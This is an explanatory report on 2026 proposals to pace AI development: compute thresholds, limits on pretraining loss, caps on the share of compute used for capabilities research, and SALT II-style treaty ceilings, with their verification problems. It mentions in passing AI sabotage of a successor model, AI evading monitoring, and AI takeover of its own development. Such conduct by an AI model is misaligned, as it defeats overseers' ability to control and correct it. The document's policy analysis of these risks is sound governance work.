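Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. That would be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because a centre of that size, running at half its maximum speed, would need almost eight months to reach it. The same centre would reach 10²⁴ in less than three days, and a centre with 1,000 H100s, which foreign agencies might never notice, would reach it in just over three weeks.

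Satellites and spies could therefore help to verify a high limit, but they could not verify a low one by themselves. Scher and colleagues would have each government search its own territory for smaller centres through sales records, interviews and compulsory reporting, with international inspectors overseeing the work. The Soviet Union would hardly have accepted this in the 1970s, when each side checked the other's silos from space.

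### Lower thresholds, revision and limits on research

The simplest response to falling compute needs is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish thought the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

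A lower threshold also covers more models. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A regulator can review a few hundred models, but the number grows with each cut in the threshold, and many of the extra models may pose little danger.

MIRI's draft allows for repeated revision. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit just when its own developers had learned to get more capability from less compute. Epoch AI doubts that revision is enough, because developers are changing how they train models and nobody yet understands how much each kind of compute adds to capability. Regulators could keep up by adjusting the threshold from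 time to time if pretraining were simply becoming more efficient.

Scher and colleagues also want to limit research by banning work on better training methods for general AI, with exceptions for safe and narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They argue that limiting only operations would let capabilities rise through better algorithms. SALT II had a similar gap because it limited launchers but not missile accuracy.

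They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and a ban would also be hard to verify. For verification, they rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and encourage to report violations. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized runs they approved for unfamiliar methods, as evidence of secret research. Relying on interviews and reports was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. If AI systems do much of the research, a small team could accomplish more in secret, and there would be fewer people to interview. But without some limit on research, a per-run limit gains only a few years.

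The 10²⁶ disclosure raises the same difficulty for agreements that depend on monitoring chips. backslashN cited Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute than Plan A assumes, more clusters are large enough to train them, and secret projects become easier.

### Limits on pretraining loss

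On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen. At each step, a model assigns a probability p to the token (piece of text) that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

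OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expected transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone was a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

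A limit on loss accounts for falling compute needs. If a better algorithm halves the operations needed to reach a given loss, the developer saves money but still has to stop at that loss. The developer can also measure loss during training, so nobody has to predict it. Verification is harder than for a limit on operations, because a foreign government can estimate operations from the number of chips and the time they run, but it cannot measure loss without access to the model.

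Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's loss by altering how they train or test it. And a limit on loss could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, strongly support his first objection. These scores come from a capability index that Anthropic uses.

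| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

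Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and Davidmanheim pointed out that this gives them a lower loss per token. Under a shared limit on loss per token, an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI model. A common test that measured loss per word or per character would remove much of this difference.

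Deliberate evasion is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and some legitimate changes in training method would be hard to distinguish from cheating.

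Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company held at a fixed loss could keep finding better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended or have the algorithms stolen. They still favour a limit on loss, preferably with limits on research into pretraining algorithms. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

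A limit on loss and a limit on operations could together restrain more than either would alone. A limit on operations that counted post-training would restrain the reinforcement learning that loss does not measure, and a limit on loss would restrain gains in pretraining efficiency that a count of operations misses. Even under both limits, a developer could use any amount of total compute for experiments and smaller runs, which is why some 2026 proposals would limit the share of compute that developers use to make models more capable.

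## Proposed limits on how AI developers divide their compute, 2026

A second family of proposals limits the share of a developer's total compute that goes to making models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warned that if a rule only delayed training runs, unused improvements in algorithms would pile up. Larsen and colleagues saw the same danger in a limit on loss. A limit on all research compute slows the search for better algorithms as well as training. It also covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would miss.

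These proposals are part of a campaign to "pace" AI, or control how fast it advances. In mid-2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on tools for this. As late as November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Limits on how companies divide their compute are one of the more detailed answers.

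### Minimums for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. In August 2026 its paper *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that American law require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference (running finished models for outside customers) and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes.

Write e for the share that serves customers, s for published safety research and c for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. If the company uses all its compute for these three purposes, then

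e + s + c = 1
e ≥ 0.70
s ≥ 0.25

and so c ≤ 0.05. A minimum for one use is therefore a sublimit on all the others. The customer minimum holds research of every kind to 30 percent, and the safety minimum reserves 25 of those 30 points. A company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 for capabilities research. It could move those 5,000 to customers or safety research, but it could not move any of the other 95,000 to capabilities. SALT II's nested limits, once full, allowed mixing in one direction in the same way.

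A company under a 70 percent minimum has to find customers for 70 percent of its compute, whereas neither side had to fill the 120 places that SALT II reserved for bombers with cruise missiles. If customers want only 50,000 of the company's 100,000 chips, and idle chips count toward the total, the company must cut its prices until demand rises or reduce its total to about 71,000. A direct cap of 5 percent on capabilities research would limit that research just as much without this problem.

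The AI Futures Project chose minimums so that companies would keep earning revenue and do more safety research. It also suggested a customer minimum of 100 percent as an emergency measure. That would amount to a pause, because any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle.

### Publishing research instead of classifying it

A minimum share of compute for safety research gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. The AI Futures Project doubted that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know much more about their own work and most projects mix both. It proposed making companies publish whatever they do with the safety share. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

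Requiring researchers to release all their code could also make safety research less useful, because they might avoid testing their methods on the company's newest models. The proposal therefore lets companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and lets researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and rise to 25 percent once the rules worked.

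Even then, some safety research would make models more capable. When the AI Futures Project modelled its minimums, it assumed that this side effect would be equivalent to spending another 5 percent of compute on capabilities, which would make a nominal limit of 5 percent work like a limit of 10 percent.

Customer use can similarly contribute to capabilities, since a company can train new models on what its old ones produce. Companies would therefore agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that companies meet both minimums, with help from whistleblowers.

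The group was confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that were between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether strict limits should start sooner, but all wanted to try a mild version immediately.

### From chip logs to an audited share

In November two members of the same circle replaced the minimums with a cap on capabilities research and worked out how to measure it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure that comes down to five steps:

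1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For inference, it also gives the model and says whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
3. AI systems and human reviewers classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
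4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error.
5. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

The conversion in the second step works like a treaty's counting rule and can greatly change the result. Suppose a company serves customers with 1,000 H100s and does research on 1,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast. Research then takes half of the raw chip-hours but 71 percent of the H100-hours.

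The published report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work. An algorithm would pick them at random, favouring larger projects. If a tenth of the compute in this group really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities work from its description.

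Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports in documents where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures. They argue that executives who face liability will check their company's numbers more carefully.

The version of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), illustrates what a company might report before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities:

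| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking customer use for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities, so their total falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The other active uses grow to about 2.7 times their earlier share. The figures are an example, not a forecast of what customers would buy.

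### How far auditors could trust the figures

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the compute it can see is used as the company says, and that the company isn't using any other compute. A company could violate these conditions by mislabelling work, hiding chips or having someone else do the work. Lifland argued that almost every plan for pacing AI depends on checking both conditions, including plans that never mention compute. For example, a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model is ineffective if the company can run the model on chips nobody monitors.

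Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to understate the share of compute they use for capabilities. They estimate that with additional measures auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If this means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent, two fifths more than it reported. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 16 percent. Nobody has tested the estimate on a company trying to get around a cap.

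Auditors may also struggle to publish their evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. A report on compute shares should be easier to release, since percentages reveal little about methods and the sampled projects would all come from outside capabilities research.

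### What counts as making models more capable

The cap depends on the classification in the third step. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers training, algorithm experiments, data preparation, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit they have no precise definition.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a fuller definition. They wanted a definition under which cutting capabilities compute would slow progress even if companies relabelled or adjusted their work to escape it. They also wanted reasonable experts to be able to agree on how it applied to a given project. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these conditions. They rejected that rule because they wanted companies to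 have compute left for safety research, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

The proposal's definition of capabilities work excludes some activities, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The proposal would drop these exclusions if they caused too many disputes. It favors counting some harmless work as capabilities work over missing work that speeds up AI, and it would not devote much effort to projects that use little compute. SALT II's rule for counting MIRVed missiles by type also favored overcounting.

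The line around capabilities work is hard to draw when a company answers customers' questions and later trains a new model on the answers. Serving customers is not itself capabilities work, but Dean and Larsen count the part of customer use that feeds into training as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrases the text first. The auditor therefore has to track how the company uses the data after serving the customer.

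The second case is research that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as a method that helps it follow instructions more reliably. Dean and Larsen would count all of it as capabilities. This closes an obvious loophole, but it makes useful safety research compete with ordinary training for compute under the cap. Under the August proposal, a company could count such research toward its safety minimum if it published the results. That rule favors safety research more, but publication would give every competitor the capabilities gains.

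### What Anthropic has disclosed

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic released measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and a possible "critical lever" for pacing AI development, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

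Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute and research driven by AI used about 12 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) adds that the company discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A limit on agents would be a nested sublimit if it were part of a limit on all research. Anthropic did not set a ceiling on its total compute.

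These are shares of research compute only, but Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough estimate of shares of all compute. The company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. If research took about two thirds, safety work took about 4 percent of the total, the same as non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example. The estimate is rough because the two sources cover different periods and one counts dollars. It suggests that, to meet the August minimums, Anthropic would have had to more than double the share for serving customers and raise the safety share about sixfold.

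Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expected the numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing, and that outside evaluators would monitor them. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that pace AI and set speed limits to prevent it from fully taking over its own development, but considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

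### A cap on shares lets the total grow

These plans cap shares of a company's compute, so the company can still use more compute for capabilities by buying more chips. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits and limits on chip supply among the possible designs, but the compute limits it prefers are percentages.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. In Dean and Larsen's example, a cap would cut capabilities compute from 66 percent of the total to 15 percent, a factor of 4.4. If total compute grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, capabilities compute would return to its old level in about 13 months, or about 16 months at OpenAI's rate. It would then keep rising, about the same number of months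 behind where it would have been without the cap.

If the cap ended, the company could also move its unrestricted chips from serving customers to research and multiply its capabilities compute several times over. The AI Futures Project compares such a reserve to "dry tinder" and worries about it most under a long international agreement.

### How long a cap would delay AI

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period when AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes very rapid. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use it to prepare something more durable, such as MIRI's proposed international agreement. They say they are not very confident in any single detail of their plan.

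The delay depends on how much research suffers when it has less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. A cut in C by a factor of 4.4 would reduce the speed of progress to about 51 percent, if labour stayed the same. But AI researchers run on chips too, and their work would count under the cap. If all research labour fell in the same proportion as compute, the speed would drop to 23 percent. The true figure would lie somewhere between, and closer to the lower one as AI did more of the research.

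METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. If Tadepalli is right, growth in research compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration, which strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

### The objection to a constant share

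The AI Futures Project raised the main objection to its own proposal, which is that most of the time gained by keeping the share constant comes while AI is still relatively weak, and less comes when AI is advancing fastest and the danger is greatest.

Suppose AI passes through four stages, and each takes half as long as the one before because AI does more of the research. Without a cap, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A cap that halves the speed of research doubles each stage, which adds 12 months to the first and only 1.5 to the last. Extra time would be worth more near the end, because more capable AI could help with safety research and with governing AI.

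A regulator could respond by tightening the limits as AI improved. The August proposal allows for this, since the government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. The AI Futures Project also suggested a different rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. In its modelling, this rule allowed faster progress than the minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

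Its preferred alternative is to limit risk directly. A company would make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its work is safe enough. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance of catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the average of their estimates to stay below a threshold. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would give a company a reason to withdraw a model it had caught trying to sabotage its successor.

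The example threshold is a 1 percent existential risk per company per month, chosen to keep the total risk of an AI takeover to about 40 percent. That target is alarming, and the arithmetic is loose. Three companies at 1 percent a month would together pass 40 percent in about 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months the example allows for the dangerous period at full speed. If pacing lengthened that period, the monthly limit would have to be lower.

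Risk estimates are also much easier to dispute than chip-hours. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap applies equally to every leading company, and an official would find it harder to excuse ignoring a violation as a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with the simpler limits and turn to risk thresholds once competent assessors were in place.

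## Combining a total compute budget with a limit on the largest runs

None of the proposals described so far limits a country's total compute, its research compute and its largest training runs together. A treaty could limit all three with nested ceilings like those of SALT II. The scheme in this section illustrates how they might work. It does not come from any government or published proposal, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

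Two countries accept four limits for each calendar year:

- T is a ceiling on all the operations that a country's AI chips perform.
- R is a smaller ceiling on the operations it uses for capabilities research, including training.
- N is the number of large training runs it may carry out. A large run is one of more than 10²⁵ operations.
- m is the most operations it may use in any one run.

Write t for a country's total AI compute, c for its capabilities research, n for the number of its large runs and r for the size of each. The rules are then

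r ≤ m for every run
n ≤ N
c ≤ R
t ≤ T

with N × m below R, and R below T. A large run counts against N, R and T at once. N corresponds to SALT II's limit on launchers, and m to its cap on how many warheads each missile could carry.

### The arithmetic for two unequal countries

Suppose the larger country has a million H100s or their equivalent. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips often wait for data or stand idle, so assume 40 percent use. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives

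10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year

If 15 percent of this may go to capabilities research, R is about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for about 19 runs of 10²⁶. A country with a tenth as many chips has enough for about two.

That ratio is realistic, since Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's. But the example's absolute numbers are too low. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, with 1.12 million belonging to Chinese owners. The larger country in the example therefore has about as many chips as China, and the United States could fit in many more than 19 runs.

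The table shows how the number of runs changes with the rules. In every row m is 10²⁶, and each country carries out as many full-sized runs as it can.

| Other limits | Larger country's runs | Smaller country's runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 126 | about 13 |
| R is 15% of each country's own compute | about 19 | about 2 |
| R is 15% of each country's own compute, and N = 3 | 3 | about 2 |
| T is 1.3 × 10²⁷ for both, and R is 15% of that | about 2 | about 2 |
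| R is 1.9 × 10²⁷ for both | about 19 | about 13 |
| R is 1.9 × 10²⁷ for both, and N = 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a limit of three large runs (N = 3) to the percentage cap cuts the larger country's maximum by 16 runs and leaves the smaller country's unchanged. Their research remains unequal because the larger country still has about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations for experiments and smaller models after its three large runs, while the smaller country uses up its whole allowance on its second run.

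The effect of an equal T depends heavily on where it is set. The larger country would have to switch off nine tenths of its chips if T were set at the smaller country's level, while neither would have to change anything at first if it were set at the larger country's level. Kumar and Manning used an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, and the smaller country would need just under three years at that rate to reach the higher ceiling.

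The fifth row shows why it matters whether R is a percentage or a fixed number. A fixed R of 1.9 × 10²⁷ is more than the smaller country's entire compute, so that country could stop serving customers and use every chip for research without reaching the limit.

### What each limit adds

Each of the four limits prevents something that the other three allow. In this example, T is 1.3 × 10²⁸, R is 1.9 × 10²⁷, N is 3 and m is 10²⁶. If the larger country starts from a permitted mix and makes one of these changes, it breaks only one limit.

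| What the larger country does | Limit it breaks |
|---|---|
| Buys another million chips and uses them all to serve customers | T |
| Carries out many small experiments that total 3 × 10²⁷ operations | R |
| Trains ten models with 10²⁶ operations each | N |
| Trains one model with 10²⁷ operations | m |

The first change carries a risk, because a country that left the treaty could switch the chips that serve customers to research and multiply its research compute by almost seven. R slows the search for better algorithms. N limits how many times a year a country can produce a new leading model whose abilities nobody can predict, and m limits how far any one run can go beyond earlier models.

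N and m would mostly constrain the larger country. N = 3 binds only a country that has enough chips for more than three full-sized runs. Under a 15 percent cap on research, that takes about 160,000 chips, and the smaller country has 100,000. If N were 19 or more, it would not bind the larger country either.

Whether m binds depends on how large a country's biggest run would be without it. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest run in a year uses between 5 and 50 percent of all the compute used to train released models. If research under R followed this pattern, the larger country's biggest run would be between about 10²⁶ and 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the smaller country's would be a tenth of that. A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore almost always bind the larger country and hardly ever bind the smaller one.

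N could also change what researchers do with their compute. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, which is the range N covers. With N = 3, the larger country could use only 16 percent of its research compute in that range. The rest would be enough for about 160 runs just below 10²⁵ operations, or for many experiments. If those experiments led to better algorithms, N would have slowed progress from the largest runs but sped up progress in algorithms. A treaty with a low N would therefore need a low R as well.

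### Who would want freedom to mix

A country with many chips would prefer percentages to equal numbers. If it has ten times as much compute as the other country and both may use 15 percent for research, it keeps its ten-to-one lead. It would oppose a low N, because that would take away most of its large runs, and it would want to move compute freely among research, customers and the military.

American leaders have so far given priority to keeping their country's lead in AI. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that America must stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026). Amodei, who favours a slowdown, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that American companies could coordinate one "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He made an agreement with authoritarian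 governments the last of his three steps.

A country with few chips would want equal numbers, and most of all a low N, since it would give up nothing. It would also want freedom to mix within its own total. To keep up, it has to use a larger share of its compute for research than its rival does, and a percentage cap would prevent this. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap of 15 percent for each country would be such a deal, and so would a freeze on chip numbers, even though it would treat both countries alike.

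Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade if it wants a mutual deal. A threat could make refusal worse for China, but it would not make second place more acceptable, so the terms would still have to offer China something better than second place.

The third interest belongs to a country with better algorithms. All four limits count operations, so they favour whoever gets the most from each operation. If one country's methods are three times as efficient, its three runs of 10²⁶ are equivalent to three runs of 3 × 10²⁶ by its rival. Such a country could accept a low m without giving up much. It would object to limits on capability or pretraining loss, which would take away this advantage, and to inspectors who might learn its methods.

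The United States has more chips and, at least for now, the leading models, so a low T or N would restrict it more than any other country. But if its algorithms are also better, a limit counted in operations suits it more than one on capability. If China led in algorithms instead, it could ask for equal numbers of operations in the name of fairness and get more capability from them than the United States would.

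Each country would probably try to limit what the other does best, as Akhromeyev did in 1987 when he answered the American limit on ICBM warheads with one on submarine warheads. The most promising exchange may be an unequal T with an equal N. The larger country could keep its data centres and customers, and the smaller one would have the same right to train leading models. Kissinger brought Ford a similar option of offsetting advantages in 1974.

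Both countries would have reasons to refuse an unequal T with an equal N. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, while one that let Chinese companies catch up would probably be unacceptable in Washington. This combination would partly preserve the advantage and partly let Chinese companies catch up. Setting the same R for both countries would not solve the problem. An R of 6 × 10²⁶ would take about 5 percent of the larger country's compute and 48 percent of the smaller country's, so the smaller one could have equal research only by giving up almost half of its other uses.

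The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined unequal total tonnages with an equal limit on the size of each ship. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and similar ships, and Japan could have 315,000. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after years of complaints at home about its smaller share. An unequal T might last longer if a compute treaty set dates for bringing the two totals closer together.

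The smaller country may also want a deal more than the larger one does. A participant in the debate over *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, observed that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement than the party in the lead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring, arguing that early warning of each side's training runs only weakens the position of a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first. The larger country would probably accept N = 3 only if it feared its own models or thought it was about to lose its lead.

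### How far large runs resemble heavy missiles

A large run concentrates compute in one model, much as an SS-18 put ten warheads on one launcher. Both are expensive and rare, and only a few countries can produce them. A limit on the total does little to restrict the most worrying missiles or runs, because a country can cut everything else first.

But heavy missiles caused worry because they gave each side a reason to strike first, and a training run does not destroy other training runs. People worry instead about what the resulting model can do, which may endanger the country that trained it as much as its rival. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that each was vulnerable to the other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

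Models are also easy to copy. When the Soviet Union scrapped an SS-18, it had ten fewer warheads. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run copies of it on every chip they have, so the amount of work the model can do depends much more on T than on N. N is also a yearly quota, whereas SALT II capped the number of launchers that existed at any one time. At three new models a year, a country would have fifteen after five years, plus every model from before the treaty. Limiting the total number of models would require countries to delete old ones, and an inspector could not confirm that no copy remained.

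A country can benefit from a rival's model without having a copy of it, which is not true of a rival's missile. Anthropic has written that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to their American rivals partly by distilling American models on a large scale. The possibility of such gains weakens the smaller country's complaint about the gap in large runs, because it can gain something from its rival's runs. It also gives the larger country a reason to accept a low N. The AI Futures Project argued that slower American progress would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

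Developers could also split a run across many small sites so that no single site looks capable of it, but this does not yet work well. The largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models by July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

Dividing a run over time is much easier. A developer can train a model with 10²⁶ operations, save it, and continue from the saved copy in a second run of the same size. With three runs a year, a chain could reach 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year and 9 × 10²⁶ by the end of the third, though no run exceeded m. A chain of ten runs, each slightly below 10²⁵ operations, could produce a model trained with almost 10²⁶ operations without using any of the three runs that N allows.

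The scheme therefore needs a counting rule that adds up all the training in a model's history. If a model starts from a saved copy, the operations used to train that copy would count too, and m would apply to the sum. The rule would close both loopholes, but a developer could not train a model further once it had reached m, even to make it safer. The rule would also miss distillation, in which a model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Inspectors could add the compute used to produce those answers if the teacher belonged to the same developer and the inspectors knew about it.

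### Counting chips and classifying work

Countries can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but AI chips look the same whether they are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, so checking the sublimits requires information about what the chips are computing.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026, with James McKeon) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside a country that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control treaties let countries check each other's compliance with agreed limits, such as those on weapon numbers. Verifying T is mostly an arms control problem, while verifying R is mostly like the IAEA's work. A treaty with both would need two very different inspection systems. Panda and McKeon think political obstacles have held back nuclear verification more than technical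 ones have, and they expect the same for AI.

T is the simplest limit to define. A treaty could count each H100-equivalent as 1.26 × 10²² operations a year whether or not it was running, so inspectors would only need to count chips. Finding all the chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, as many as the larger country has in the example.

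Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, that is enough power for 1.5 million H100s, more than the 1.12 million chips of all kinds in the other count. The two estimates use different methods, and newer chips draw more power than an H100, but a treaty limit could hardly be based on either estimate.

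Satellites can find the largest sites. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its test sample, but missed all four smaller ones. The larger data centres have rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for buildings of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If a country hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think others could rule out secret sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

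The treaty would also have to say whose total a chip counts towards. Data centres in Malaysia have become an important source of computing power for Chinese AI companies (Parekh 2026, *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*). If chips counted by location, these would fall outside both totals, since Malaysia is not a party. Inspectors would need the data centres' customer records to count them by user instead. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, which might reduce the problem but would not settle how to count the chips already there.

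R is much harder to check. A United Nations brief (2025) says that inspectors could, now or in the near future, verify the amount of compute and how a developer divides it between training and inference. But R separates capabilities research from everything else, and both training and inference can be used for either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

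People could do some of this work instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading companies, with access to messages, code and records of chip use. They would start with the jobs that use the most compute, which should work well for N and m because they would see the large runs first. It would work less well for R, because a million experiments of 10²¹ operations each add up to more than half of the larger country's allowance. The inspectors could check a random sample, as Dean and Larsen suggested for companies, but they would rely on each company's own descriptions of its work.

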